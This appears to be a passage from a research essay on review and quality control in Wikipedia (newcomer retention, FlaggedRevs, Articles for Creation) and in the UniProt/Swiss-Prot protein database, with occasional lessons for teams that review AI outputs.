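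Kane and Ransbotham (2012), in *Collaborative Development in Wikipedia*, studied all 16,068 articles that Wikipedia's medical volunteers maintained in June 2009. The volunteers grade these articles on a seven-point scale, from "stub" to "featured". Two fourth-year medical students rated 120 randomly chosen articles and settled their differences, and their ratings agreed with the volunteers' grades 90% of the time. This is encouraging evidence that an open community can tell its good articles from its bad ones, but the students judged overall quality and did not check each statement against a medical reference.

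Articles with more contributors had higher grades up to a point, after which additional contributors were associated with lower grades. Part of this is probably reverse causation, since Kane and Ransbotham found that better articles also attract more readers, some of whom become editors. Still, the pattern fits how open editing is supposed to work, because an error survives until somebody notices it and few people read an obscure article.

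Correction also depends on who participates. The most disturbing example in *The Challenge of Peer-Produced Websites* (Joseph, 2025), a profile of the communication researcher Benjamin Mako Hill, is the Croatian Wikipedia. A group of far-right nationalists took over its administrative positions and banned people who disagreed with them. The wider Wikipedia community needed ten years to fix this. A project can have open editing in principle while a small group decides which corrections survive.

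### Experts among the editors

Open editing lets experts contribute but gives them no special authority. A solar physicist who edits the article on the Sun has the same standing as any other editor.

*Assessing the Contribution of Subject-matter Experts to Wikipedia* (2020) estimates that roughly 10% to 30% of contributors have substantial expertise in the topics they edit, though the share varies considerably by topic. The researchers identified people with credentials by comparing editors' user pages with outside sources such as Google Scholar, then trained a classifier on those people's editing patterns to find other likely experts. The estimate assumes that experts who conceal their identity edit much like those who disclose it.

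This is compatible with a survey that Nature ran alongside its comparison. Fewer than 10% of the more than 1,000 Nature authors surveyed said they helped to update Wikipedia, but a small share of the world's scientists can still make up a large share of an encyclopedia's editors.

The comparison with Britannica therefore tested the absence of required expert approval more than the absence of experts. Nupedia's experts spent their time approving 24 topics, several times each. Wikipedia let experts correct whatever they noticed without making other contributors wait for them.

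### Why fewer newcomers stayed

Open editing on Wikipedia depends on a steady supply of people who notice errors. The number of registered users making at least five edits a month on the English edition peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then began to fall.

To find out why, Halfaker and colleagues drew 100 newcomers at random from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Coders looked at each person's first editing session without seeing its date and sorted the newcomers into four groups: vandals, people doing damage for fun, well-meaning people who produced nothing useful, and valuable contributors. The last two groups counted as desirable newcomers.

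The share of newcomers who were desirable fell from 92% in early 2005 to 80% in early 2006, then stayed roughly level. The treatment of desirable newcomers changed more. In the first half of 2006, 6.1% of them had an edit from their first session reverted (completely undone), and a year later 18.2% did. Over the same period, the share still editing at least two months after that session fell from 25.6% to 11.7%, and it did not recover. Each half-year's sample contained only about 80 desirable newcomers, so 6.1% is about five people, and the trend over several years is more reliable than any single figure.

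Across the whole period, desirable newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session had about 40% lower odds of staying than others who joined at a similar time and made a similar number of edits. This is a correlation, and well-meaning newcomers whose edits are reverted may be less skilled or less committed than the others and might have left anyway.

The figures also suggest that first-session reverts account for only a small part of the decline. Even if every such revert had driven the newcomer away, the rise from 6.1% to 18.2% would have reduced the share who stayed from 25.6% to about 22%, nearly twice the actual 11.7%. Other kinds of rejection probably contributed, such as the deletion of newcomers' articles, which was associated with an even larger drop in the odds of staying. But Halfaker and colleagues' model also shows a decline over the years that rejection does not account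 for, and they claim only that Wikipedia's reaction to its own growth partly caused the loss.

### Faster tools and harder rules

Part of that reaction came from software. Bots such as ClueBot NG removed more than 40,000 cases of obvious vandalism a month without human help, with a median delay of five seconds. Other tools, such as Huggle, show a person suspicious edits one after another, to approve or reject with a single click. Among desirable newcomers whose edits were reverted, the share reverted by these bots and tools rose from zero in 2006 to about 40% by 2010.

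By custom, a contributor who disagrees with a revert raises it on the article's discussion page, and the person who made the revert answers. In 2010, editors who reverted by hand answered 56% of newcomers' posts, users of Twinkle, which adds shortcuts to the ordinary website, answered 53%, and Huggle users answered 7%. Twinkle's rate suggests that software assistance alone does not stop editors from replying. Huggle's design, which constantly presents the next case, may discourage replies more, though the people who choose Huggle may also be less inclined to talk.

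Newcomers whose edits were reverted with a tool were less likely to stay than those whose edits were reverted in other ways. Among desirable newcomers, this difference was barely statistically significant, and its size is very uncertain. Halfaker and colleagues plausibly suggest that it arises because editors used to rework a clumsy contribution until it was useful, whereas editors using a tool with two buttons are more inclined to simply accept or reject it.

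The rules also became harder to add to or change. In 2005 the community accepted 27 of 217 proposals for new policies, or 12%. In 2006 it accepted 24 of 348, or 7%, and in 2011 people made only 16 proposals. Changes to existing rules became more likely to fail, especially when newer editors made them, so newcomers had little chance of altering the long list of rules they faced.

Losing newcomers is less of a problem when people check AI, because a language model keeps working after a reviewer rejects its output. But human labellers who never hear why a senior reviewer overruled them cannot learn from the decision, and some may leave.

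### The same pattern on other wikis

English Wikipedia is a single, very unusual site, and its decline coincided with the rise of Facebook and smartphones. *Revisiting “The Rise and Decline” in a Population of Peer Production Projects*, by TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill, therefore repeated much of the analysis on 740 wikis hosted by Wikia (now Fandom), where anyone can start a wiki. Their own summary, *Revisiting the ‘Rise and Decline’* (Community Data Science Collective, 2018), gives the number as 769.

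The average wiki also grew for a few years, levelled off and declined. As wikis aged, editors reverted newcomers more often and fewer newcomers stayed. Newcomers who were reverted were less likely to stay. Newer editors also had more trouble changing the rules. Most of the estimates were close to those for Wikipedia. The wikis peaked at similar ages but in different calendar years, which makes Facebook or smartphones an unlikely general cause of the decline. The Signpost (2020) makes the same point about communities that peaked later than the English Wikipedia.

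The replication leaves two gaps. Wikia had too few bots and editing tools to test whether they drive newcomers away, so the evidence on tools still comes from one site. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also did not separate well-meaning newcomers from vandals, partly because they could not read many of the languages involved. They argued that this step had made little difference in the original study and that vandalism seemed rarer on Wikia. The study shows that the pattern is common, but it provides no better evidence than the original that rejection causes people to leave. The researchers say that no existing work, including their own, satisfactorily explains the rise and decline.

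One possible explanation for the decline is that the easy work runs out. Hill rejects this because attempts to contribute keep increasing after the amount of new content starts to fall. Hill's team also studied a fan site whose manager was proud of changes that had stopped more than 70% of bad contributions. The team found that good contributions had fallen by 20% to 40% as well, and nobody in the community had noticed. People who give up before submitting anything leave no record. Teams that filter AI outputs, by contrast, can keep what they reject and check a sample of it.

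### Attempts to keep newcomers

Several groups have since tried to help newcomers directly. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (Zhou, Chen and Budak, 2026) reviews earlier trials and adds a new study. Random assignment gives much better evidence of cause than comparing newcomers who happened to have different experiences.

| Remedy | How the groups differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
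| Symbolic award on German Wikipedia | Random choice | 42% active the following month, against 35% without the award |
| Invitation to the Teahouse, a page for newcomers' questions | Random choice | More newcomers continued editing |
| The Wikipedia Adventure, a tutorial in the form of a game | Random choice | No significant increase in contributions |
| Newcomer Homepage | Random choice | No increase in the share who stayed |
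| MoodBar, a link for reporting how editing was going | Week of registration | 0.22 percentage points more active after 180 days |
| Reply from a mentor | Whether a reply came, with statistical adjustment | 1.8 percentage points more editing an article within 14 days |

The largest trial tested the Newcomer Homepage, which suggested easy tasks, linked to help pages and offered a mentor. In *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage*, Warncke-Wang, Ho and colleagues (2023) followed 244,060 new accounts on 27 Wikipedias in languages other than English. A random 80% of the accounts received the homepage. Among the rest, 23.1% made an edit on their first day that survived for 48 hours. The homepage raised this by less than one percentage point. It had no detectable effect on whether people came back within two weeks or up to six months later, on how much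 they edited, or on how often others reverted them.

The small average effect combined opposite effects on different groups. People who said they had registered only to read Wikipedia became more likely to edit. But about a quarter of newcomers were in the middle of an edit when they registered, and the homepage seems to have distracted some of them from finishing. Its designers later stopped showing the homepage to such people until they had saved their edit.

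This null result does not refute Halfaker and colleagues, because the homepage changed what newcomers saw before they edited but not the share of their work that experienced editors rejected. A direct test would need to vary how editors treat imperfect contributions. The two successful trials, of the award and the Teahouse, do not contradict the homepage result either, because they involved only newcomers who had already shown some promise.

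MoodBar gave newcomers a link for sending a short message about their first edits, and volunteers replied. Ciampaglia and Taraborelli (2014), in *MoodBar*, compared people who joined in late May and early June 2012, when the link was visible, with those who joined in the next two weeks, when it was hidden. The gain in retention was tiny because very few people used the link. The timing also weakens the comparison, since different people may join Wikipedia once school terms end.

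Zhou and colleagues studied the mentors whom the English Wikipedia assigns to new accounts. Of 34,073 newcomers who asked their mentor a question, about 77% received a reply. Those who received one were 4.6 percentage points more likely to edit an article in the next two weeks. When the researchers adjusted for 164 characteristics, such as earlier edits and the wording of the question, the gap shrank to 1.8 points (22.2% against 20.3%). More than half of the raw difference therefore arose because mentors tended to answer people who were more likely to edit anyway. Halfaker and colleagues adjusted for only a handful of characteristics, so the same kind of bias may inflate their estimates of the harm from reverts.

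Even the 1.8-point effect is uncertain. Newcomers edit most in the hours just after asking, so the result depends on when the two weeks start for newcomers who never got a reply. The main analysis assigned them a hypothetical reply time, drawn from the delays other newcomers experienced. When Zhou and colleagues instead started the two weeks at the question for everyone, the effect fell to 0.9 points, and they could not rule out an effect of zero.

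Replies seemed to help people who asked about rules or how to do something specific, but had no detectable effect on those who did not know what to work on. People who got faster replies edited more afterwards, though this may be because quick mentors are also better in other ways.

Mentoring also takes time from the experienced editors who check everyone else's work. Between 22% and 28% of newcomers' questions went unanswered each year from 2021 to 2026.

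## Wikipedia's review queues: FlaggedRevs and Articles for Creation

Nupedia and Wikipedia differed in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of expert approval. Better evidence comes from Wikipedia communities that began reviewing contributions before publication years after their sites had opened, because one rule changed while the project stayed largely the same. Since 2008, several language editions have hidden newcomers' edits until a reviewer approves them. On the English Wikipedia, most newcomers who want to start an article have to submit a draft for review. Neither system requires reviewers to know the subject, so both provide evidence about the effects of delaying and rejecting contributions, but not about the effects of reviewers' expertise.

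### How FlaggedRevs holds an edit

FlaggedRevs, short for Flagged Revisions, is an addition to Wikipedia's software. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, developed it with its German chapter. FlaggedRevs divides editors into trusted and untrusted. Untrusted editors are usually those who have no account or whose accounts are new or little used.

A trusted editor's change appears at once. When an untrusted editor changes an article, the software puts the new version in a queue and keeps showing readers the last approved one. A reviewer, a trusted volunteer, can approve the edit, correct it before approving it, or revert it. Reviewers look mainly for vandalism and obvious mistakes.

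On the German Wikipedia, account holders automatically become trusted once they have made 300 edits and explained at least 30 of them in a comment. This keeps regular contributors' edits out of the review queue, but people without accounts stay untrusted however much they write.

### Results from 17 editions

Tran and colleagues studied 17 Wikipedias, from German and Russian to Albanian and Interlingua, for 12 months before and after each adopted FlaggedRevs. They used an interrupted time series, which fits one line to the monthly figures before a change and another to those after it, then tests whether the level jumped or the slope changed. To keep the largest editions from dominating, they expressed each edition's figures in standard deviations, a measure of how much its monthly figures varied. They counted an edit as bad if somebody later reverted it.

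| Immediate change, in standard deviations | People without accounts | First-time editors with accounts | All editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad edits that readers could see | −1.78 | −1.76 | −1.27 |
| Bad edits submitted | −0.54 | 0.02 | −0.40 |
| Share of edits that were bad | −0.08 | 0.10 | −0.33 |
| All edits submitted | −0.63 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

The large falls in the first row are clear evidence that the system served its main purpose. They depended on the reviewers as well as the software, because a reviewer who approved every edit would have let the bad ones through.

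There is little sign that people edited more carefully because they expected a review, since the share of bad edits barely changed among those whose work reviewers checked. However, people without accounts contributed less. Tran and colleagues write that this result fails the stricter test they used because they were making many comparisons, but the figures in their table would pass it. Since the share of bad edits stayed about the same, the lost edits were probably about as good as the ones that remained, so Wikipedia lost useful work along with vandalism.

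To see whether newcomers came back, the researchers followed almost two million who first edited within 90 days of the switch. Among account holders whose first edits never became public, about 67% had returned for a second session, and that rate fell by about 2% under FlaggedRevs, or roughly one percentage point based on the model's coefficients. The coefficients imply practically no change for account holders whose first edits did become public. This suggests that refusal discourages people more than a wait does, although the difference between the two groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The study also set a low bar for returning, since it counted any second session within 60 days.

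### What the study could have missed

Most of the other results were null, but with only 17 editions a null result can hide a moderate effect. Tran and colleagues ran simulations and found that their method would detect an immediate change of 0.4 standard deviations at least 80% of the time. Suppose an edition gets about 10,000 edits a month from people without accounts, with a standard deviation of 2,000. A loss of 800 edits a month would be about the smallest the study could reliably detect, and it would probably miss a loss of 400.

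A gradual slowdown is even harder to rule out. After the switch, the trend in total edits was lower by 0.064 standard deviations a month, which again narrowly missed statistical significance. Over a year, that would be about three-quarters of a standard deviation, more than the immediate loss among people without accounts. Total edits levelled off, but the study had no comparison group of editions without FlaggedRevs, so a general slowdown across Wikipedia could have caused this.

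In April 2018 the Hungarian Wikipedia made the opposite change, showing every edit immediately and using FlaggedRevs only to organise checking afterwards. *Analyze effect of huwiki FlaggedRevs configuration change on problematic edits*, a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, the developers' public task tracker, reports that people without accounts then made about 33% more edits, while the number from account holders did not change. A program that scores edits rated about 35% of those from people without accounts as probably damaging, up from 32%. Each month the community gained about 2,000 useful edits from people without accounts, along with some 500 acts of vandalism and 800 well-meant edits that needed repair. The volunteer who did the analysis saw no effect on whether new editors stayed.

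These are noisy data from one small edition, but they fit the larger study's finding that holding edits mainly reduces casual contributions. The hold lost roughly three useful edits for every two bad ones it avoided. A community could reasonably accept or reject that tradeoff, and the Hungarian one seems to have changed its mind, since it restored the hold in December 2020.

The Wikimedia Foundation stopped offering FlaggedRevs to further editions in 2017, citing technical problems and the cost of staff time. Its employees had also long suspected that the system held back growth in the number of new editors. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Understanding the usage and impact of the Flagged Revisions extension*, one of them concedes that, as far as he can tell, the Foundation never supported this suspicion with solid data. A study that followed in 2025 consisted of interviews with six experienced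 editors, so it provided little evidence about newcomers.

### Two hours in German, 13 days in Russian

The average effect combines 17 editions whose review queues differed widely. When Tran and colleagues wrote, the German Wikipedia had 19,994 reviewers, and the median wait for an edit by someone without an account was two hours. The Russian Wikipedia had about an eighth as many reviewers (2,422), but its median wait was more than 150 times as long, at over 13 days.

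Queueing theory predicts this pattern when one team has spare capacity and the other is at or near its limit. The comparison is imperfect because the two editions may receive different numbers of edits, and many people with reviewing rights may rarely use those rights. The Russian problem has lasted, though. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Baseline*, which measured these queues around the start of 2024, mentions a large Russian backlog.

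Tran and colleagues did not report whether newcomers left more often where the wait was longer, so their results cannot show that a 13-day wait is harmless. Anyone planning to hold AI outputs for approval should first work out how much spare time the reviewers have, because readers and editors of the German and Russian Wikipedias had very different experiences with much the same software.

### How Articles for Creation works

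FlaggedRevs handles changes to existing articles, while Articles for Creation, on the English Wikipedia, handles new ones. A newcomer writes a draft in a separate area of the site and submits it. A volunteer reviewer then checks for serious problems such as copied text, decides whether the topic qualifies for an article, and judges whether the draft is neutral and well sourced. The test for topics, called notability, usually requires substantial coverage in independent sources.

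Reviewers move accepted drafts into the encyclopedia. If they decline a draft, they give a reason, and the author may revise and resubmit it. Reviewers can now also reject a draft, which means the topic is unsuitable and the author should stop trying. Drafts that nobody improves for six months become eligible for deletion.

*Accept, decline, postpone* (Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker, 2014) investigated whether Articles for Creation had made newcomers less productive. Among newcomers who created a page, the number of articles per person that stayed in the encyclopedia for at least 30 days fell sharply in early 2011. Newcomers' use of Articles for Creation rose steeply from the middle of that year.

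Reviewers handled 65.5% of submissions within a day, and only 11% waited more than a week. Some authors never came back even when a review arrived within four minutes, so delay alone does not explain why they left. A larger loss occurred before review. Of the newcomers' drafts that were more than a year old, 29.4% had never reached a reviewer, apparently because many authors did not understand that they had to submit them.

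The evidence was stronger for the second possible cause, isolation. Search engines did not index the drafts and articles did not link to them, so few people came across them. In each of their first four weeks, drafts attracted fewer other editors than articles started directly in the encyclopedia, and those editors made fewer changes. They altered more text in drafts than in articles during the first week, but less afterwards.

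One biography shows how a draft can stall in isolation. It entered the process in February 2011 and had its first review 11 hours later, but it was still unpublished in May 2014. By then its author had written three versions. Seven editors had handled these drafts, but they had only sorted them, apart from making a single change to the content.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that review before publication reduced newcomers' productivity, but their data support this only weakly. The fall in surviving articles began some months before the steep rise in drafts, and people who choose to write a draft may differ from those who publish directly. The study gives better evidence of how a promising draft gets stuck than of how many articles Wikipedia lost.

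### Cautious reviewers without subject knowledge

Schneider and colleagues also reviewed drafts and observed discussions about the reviewing. They found that declining a draft was the safest choice for reviewers. Other editors publicly criticised reviewers who accepted weak articles. Authors complained about wrongful refusals too, but they could always resubmit a declined draft, so reviewers had less to fear from that mistake.

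Reviewers knew Wikipedia's rules but not necessarily the subject. The same person might judge drafts about a First World War soldier, a South African band and an Indian village in one day. One reviewer declined an article for inadequate references, although all of them were to medical journals. After the author asked for help on the medical volunteers' page, another reviewer accepted the article within an hour, with the references unchanged. A draft about an Emmy-winning television programme was declined twice and appeared 15 months after its author started it.

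In the medical case, an expert helped with a single decision that a generalist had got wrong. Sending every draft to a specialist would have made the queue much longer. Schneider and colleagues propose matching promising drafts to editors with the right interests, and splitting the review into separate checks, such as copyright and notability, that different people could do. Both ideas would suit teams that review AI outputs, where a generalist can often check the format and sources but not the medical content.

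Lumino's *Why we're pulling back the curtain on AfC* analyzes 1,009 drafts from late 2025 that had passed a first quick check. The agency sells Wikipedia services, so it has a commercial interest in portraying the process as difficult. Reviewers approved 27% of the drafts and declined 68%. Approval rates ranged from 48% for arts and culture to 15% for business, probably because much of the business material was promotional. Signs of AI writing had become one of the most common reasons for declining a draft.

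The work was also unevenly spread. Of the 219 people who reviewed drafts in Lumino's sample, 112 reviewed just one, while 11 handled about 40% of the total. If a few of those 11 left, the queue would grow quickly even though the list of reviewers would be almost as long as before.

### The trial that sent newcomers to the draft queue

Until September 2017, anyone with an account could publish a new article on the English Wikipedia immediately. Volunteers had voted in 2011 for a trial that would restrict this to people with at least ten edits and an account at least four days old. The Wikimedia Foundation refused, then agreed in 2017 to run the trial as a research project. From 14 September 2017 to 14 March 2018, people who did not meet these requirements and tried to create an article saw a page offering them a practice area, suggested tasks or a guide to writing a draft.

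*Autoconfirmed article creation trial/Post-trial Research Report* (Morten Warncke-Wang, 2018) compared the first two months of the trial with the same season in earlier years. The expected number of submissions comes from *Research:Autoconfirmed article creation trial*, the project's more detailed record.

| Measure | Earlier years or forecast | During the trial |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts per month | 153,600 | 151,000 |
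| New accounts that edited in both their first and fifth weeks | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| The same, for people who created a draft | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| Drafts submitted for review per day | 53.9 | 137 |

Overall retention rose slightly, but it had already been rising, and Warncke-Wang does not credit the trial with the increase. Retention fell among people who created drafts, but this is misleading because that group now included many who would previously have published an article directly. When Warncke-Wang compared them with people who had earlier created either drafts or articles, the difference was no longer significant.

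Fewer unsuitable pages appeared in the encyclopedia, and deletions dropped. But quality did not change among new articles that passed an automatic screen for spam, vandalism and attacks. Reviewers kept out the worst material but did not improve the rest, much as they had with FlaggedRevs.

The number of articles did not grow significantly more slowly either. This is surprising, because earlier counts suggested that new users had been creating 50 to 100 lasting articles a day. Some of them may have waited four days or gone through the draft process. Growth had also begun to slow several months before the trial, which would have made a loss of this size hard to detect.

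The effect on the queues was much clearer. New Pages Patrol, a group of volunteers who normally check new articles after they appear, had a backlog of more than 14,000 articles when the trial began. The group reduced it considerably, though mainly through an organised drive in December and January. Articles for Creation received about 83 more submissions a day than expected, or roughly 5,000 over two months, and its backlog grew faster than in any earlier period in the data. The new rule had shifted work from one group of volunteers to another without adding reviewers to the second.

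When the trial ended, the old rule returned for a time. Kudpung's *ACTRIAL wrap-up* (2018) reports that New Pages Patrol soon noticed many more unsuitable articles and a growing backlog. Kudpung had argued for the restriction and gives no figures, but the return of these problems once the restriction was lifted is more persuasive than a simple before-and-after comparison. In April 2018 the community voted 207 to 26 to make the restriction permanent (Wikipedia, *Autoconfirmed article creation trial*). The Signpost (2018) called this the most important change in editing policy since 2005.

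### Why a held edit may cost less than a declined article

A typical held edit is small, and if the reviewer releases it, the contributor has nothing more to do. While it waits, other editors can find it in the article's history and build on it. A draft may represent hours of work, and it will probably come back with a reference to an unfamiliar rule. Its author then has to understand the objection, fix the draft alone and submit it again. This plausibly discourages people more than having an edit held, even if both reviews take the same time.

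Some of the evidence fits. FlaggedRevs had almost no estimated effect on account holders whose first edits became public. Quick reviews did not save many drafts. Halfaker and colleagues also found that newcomers were even less likely to stay after their article was deleted than after their edit was reverted.

The 2017 trial is the main evidence against this explanation. It more than doubled submissions to the draft queue, but newcomers stayed at least as often as before. If drafting were much more discouraging than publishing directly, retention should have fallen.

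One could reply that publishing directly was already harsh. Patrollers marked unsuitable articles for deletion within minutes, and administrators typically deleted them within half an hour, sometimes while the author was still writing. For many newcomers, the trial replaced a fast deletion with a declined or forgotten draft. Its results may therefore reflect how badly the old system treated beginners more than how well the new one did.

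There is therefore a fairly good case that short holds do little harm, at least for people with accounts, but long holds are largely untested. Reviewing whole articles plausibly does more harm, though this appears more as unfinished work than as people leaving. Warncke-Wang found that only about 1.2% of pages created in the draft area were ever published. Many of the others were advertisements, tests or abandoned fragments, and nobody knows how many could have become articles with some help. To find out, Wikipedia would have to take drafts of similar promise and choose at random which ones to publish for others to improve.

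Articles for Creation discourages authors and leaves drafts unfinished, and the second problem matters more for people checking AI outputs. A FlaggedRevs reviewer can correct a small mistake and release the edit in one step, whereas reviewers at Articles for Creation usually leave the repair to the author, who may never return. A review system that only lets people approve or refuse an AI's answer will discard many answers that a reviewer could have fixed in a minute.

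## Swiss-Prot and ClinVar: databases that mark what experts have checked

Citizendium let people read articles that no expert had approved, and it marked the approved ones. Two biomedical databases have applied the same idea to millions of records. UniProt describes proteins, and ClinVar collects judgments about whether particular variants (differences in human DNA) cause disease. Experts have certified well under 1% of the records in each database. The rest are also public, with labels showing how much they have been checked.

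### Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL

Swiss-Prot, the older part of UniProt, appeared in 1986. Its curators are biologists who read research papers and summarise what each protein does. It had around 10,000 entries in 1989, according to *The PROSITE database for protein families, domains, and sites*. As DNA sequencing sped up, laboratories found new proteins much faster than curators could read about them. So in 1996 the project added TrEMBL, where computers annotate entries without waiting for a curator. The two became sections of a single database in 2003, but Swiss-Prot entries are still labelled "reviewed" and TrEMBL entries "unreviewed".

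Swiss-Prot had 576,073 entries in November 2026, according to UniProt's statistics. TrEMBL, which holds the unreviewed entries, had 202.6 million in January, according to that month's release notes (UniProt, 2026), but a large clear-out should since have reduced it to about 140 million. Curators have therefore reviewed roughly 0.4% of all entries. Judging by earlier statistics (UniProt, 2025), Swiss-Prot has grown by only about 2,400 entries since June 2025. At that pace, reviewing everything in TrEMBL would take about 80,000 years.

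A Swiss-Prot entry can be marked "reviewed" even if no one has studied the protein in a laboratory. For 67% of entries, the evidence that the protein exists is its similarity to a known one, and only 21% have direct evidence. An entry can also change without a curator rereading it. The November release revised the annotations of 506,048 entries, or 88% of Swiss-Prot, so most of those changes must have been automatic.

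### From a paper to an entry

*Expert curation in UniProtKB* (Poux, Magrane and colleagues, 2014) describes how the curators work. Most have doctorates and laboratory experience. A curator usually picks a protein and searches for it in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. Curators also scan the contents of 13 leading journals each week, watch for newly solved protein structures and follow up on messages from users.

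The curator then triages the search results, usually by reading only the abstracts, and looks more closely at the promising papers. Some search results have nothing to do with proteins, or mention one only as a marker for something else. Others repeat what the entry already contains, review older work or offer weak evidence. A paper may also contain usable information that is not important enough to add now.

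The curator reads the selected papers in full, checks the protein's sequence, tries to reconcile conflicting results and writes the entry using standard terms. Each statement in the entry cites its source, which may be a paper, an annotation rule or an algorithm (*Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration*).

The human enzyme SIRT5 shows why this takes expertise. Early experiments suggested that it removed small chemical tags called acetyl groups from other proteins, and biologists accepted this for years. In 2011 two studies found that it was much better at removing two other tags, succinyl and malonyl groups. The curators added the new functions. They kept the old one because the test-tube result was real and some researchers were still publishing on it, but they added a warning that it might not occur in living cells. Based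 on three key papers, they rewrote the human and mouse entries, annotated a related protein in the malaria parasite and marked the positions of tags in 28 entries.

### Whether curators can keep up

Critics have long doubted that a small staff can keep up with more than a million new biomedical papers a year. In *On expert curation and scalability*, Poux, Arighi and colleagues (2017) tried to answer them by counting the papers that curators reject as well as those they use. Swiss-Prot fully curated 8,000 to 10,000 papers a year, apparently less than 1% of the literature. The researchers classified three sets of papers to see how many of the remaining papers mattered.

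| Papers examined | Number | Outside Swiss-Prot's scope | New and worth curating in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample from PubMed, 2013–2015 | 500 | 452 (90%) | 10 (2%) |
| Everything in 13 leading journals over six months | 5,013 | 3,259 (65%) | 659 (13%) |
| Papers that five curators met in routine work over six months | 4,680 | 1,339 (29%) | 814 (17%) |

In the random sample, 19 papers contained relevant information, but nine would have added little to the existing entries. The routine searches found 1,398 relevant papers, of which 584 were already in the database. From the 17% that remained, the researchers estimated that the whole team evaluates 50,000 to 70,000 papers a year. The published total therefore reflects only part of the curators' work, just as a count of accepted articles would reflect only part of the work of Wikipedia's draft reviewers.

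Two curators independently put the 500 random papers into the same categories more than 99% of the time. Agreement was this high partly because nine in ten papers were obviously irrelevant. But the curators disagreed on fewer than five papers, so they must have agreed on at least about 90% of the 48 that were in scope.

Poux and colleagues conclude that expert curation is "scalable". They work on the database and had an interest in persuading its funders, but they published the figures needed to test the claim. They estimate that 20,000 to 25,000 papers a year are worth curating and that Swiss-Prot covers 35% to 45% of the relevant literature, which means curators were missing more than half of it. Their estimate of how many papers are worth curating is also imprecise, since ten papers out of 500 is consistent with a true share between about 1% and 3.7%, or 10,000 to 37,000 papers in every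 million.

They reply that the missing papers are not all a backlog, because a new paper often makes several older ones redundant. Coverage was above 50% for human proteins, and they thought a reasonable increase in funding would let the team cover the vast majority of relevant papers. This is plausible, but it is an argument for hiring more curators. Triage makes the workload much smaller, but the workload still grows with the literature. If the literature doubled and 2% of it remained worth curating, the curators would have twice as much to read.

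The size of the backlog also depends on how strictly curators select papers. In the 13 journals, they marked 681 papers "not priority" and selected 659. An overloaded team could mark more papers "not priority" without its backlog looking any worse, so a team that triages AI outputs should record how many it sets aside as well as how many are waiting.

Swiss-Prot's list of references grew by about 8,000 between June 2025 and November 2026, or some 5,800 a year. This is not quite the same measure as papers curated, but it suggests that curation is no faster than it was in the 2010s. The 2017 claim was about the literature, not about every protein in TrEMBL, most of which have no papers for curators to read.

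### One judgment applied to thousands of proteins

UniProt describes those proteins by propagation, which means using a rule or a trained model to apply one expert judgment to many similar items. Proteins that share an ancestor often have the same function, so curators study the well-understood members of a family and write a rule listing the conditions another protein must meet to receive the same description. Software then applies the rule throughout TrEMBL.

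The rule for SIRT5's family covered more than 3,000 entries. The malaria parasite's version of the enzyme lacks the parts that bind succinyl and malonyl groups and removes different tags, so the rule could not copy the human enzyme's description to the whole family. It lists the removal of succinyl and malonyl groups as functions only for proteins that have those parts, and gives other family members a more general description. It does not apply to more distant relatives.

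Those conditions matter because biologists had already made this kind of mistake with the same proteins. Mammals have seven enzymes of this type. Experiments had shown that three of them were good at removing acetyl groups, and databases extended that description to the other four because their sequences were similar. Those four turned out to remove acetyl groups very weakly or not at all.

Orchard and Hermjakob (2015), in *Shared resources, shared costs*, point out that automatic annotation of this kind needs curated entries to copy from, so a mistake in one entry can spread to many. In one case, a Swiss-Prot curator over-interpreted a paper that had only partly characterised a protein, and the error lasted 20 years and spread to other databases. Poux and colleagues (2014) regretted that the scientists who found the error published their discovery without first telling UniProt. They also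 cite a study of 37 enzyme families in which errors were much more common in automatically annotated databases than in curated ones. The study shows that automatic annotation is riskier, but it does not measure how many errors come from rules with careful conditions.

With propagation, correcting a rule can correct every entry that depends on it, but only if each entry records which rule it used. The correction does not reach copies in other databases. People who apply one expert's verdict to thousands of similar AI outputs would likewise need to record which verdict each label came from, and they would need a way to notify anyone who has already trained a model on the labels.

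Much of the newer propagation involves less expert judgment. Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *UniProt*, report that one update to an automatic rule-generating system produced 9,141 new rules and almost 120 million predictions, or about 13,000 per rule. ProtNLM, a language model from Google, has given descriptive names to more than 28 million previously "uncharacterized" proteins. Automated predictions are not always good enough to publish. When UniProt invited outside teams to predict which parts of proteins bind metals, every team's results contained many false positives.

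### Help from researchers and language models

Since 2019, UniProt has also let any researcher with an ORCID, an identifier for scientists, attach a paper to an entry and add a short description. A curator checks that the paper matches the protein and that the description is concise and appropriate. The submission then appears within two days, with the contributor's name and separate from the curators' own annotations (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *A crowdsourcing open platform for literature curation in UniProt*).

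By mid-2024 people had made 3,967 submissions, which added 1,744 papers. The staff curate that many papers in two or three months, and more thoroughly. The contributions are most useful in areas the staff have no time to cover. One specialist in salt-loving microbes had made more than 250 submissions by 2021. A parasitologist had recruited colleagues to help describe the proteins of *Giardia*, which had 66 reviewed entries and 43,668 unreviewed ones.

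Orchard and Hermjakob describe how the journal *FEBS Letters* had earlier asked authors to summarise their own results in a simple spreadsheet. Few of these experts were keen, and curators ended up filling it in for them. PomBase, the database for a species of yeast, had more success, perhaps because its research community is small enough for the staff to approach people personally.

At the end of 2024, UniProt was using machine learning to select papers and testing whether language models could draft annotations. It was also considering sending AI-written drafts to the papers' authors for review. Authors would have less work than they did with the spreadsheet, since correcting a paragraph about one's own work is easier than writing one. But Bateman and colleagues did not report how accurate the drafts were or how much time they saved, and curators may save little time if they have to check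 every sentence against the paper.

### Limits on the unreviewed part

Publishing unreviewed material causes problems even when no expert reads it. Laboratories repeatedly sequence the same species, so TrEMBL was filling with near-identical proteins that slowed searches and cluttered the results. UniProt's *Capturing the Diversity of Life* (2025) announced that the database would keep one representative set of proteins for most species, and several for the more varied ones. Unreviewed proteins outside these sets would stay only if they had important evidence, such as a known structure. UniProt expected this to cover 34% more species with 43% fewer proteins.

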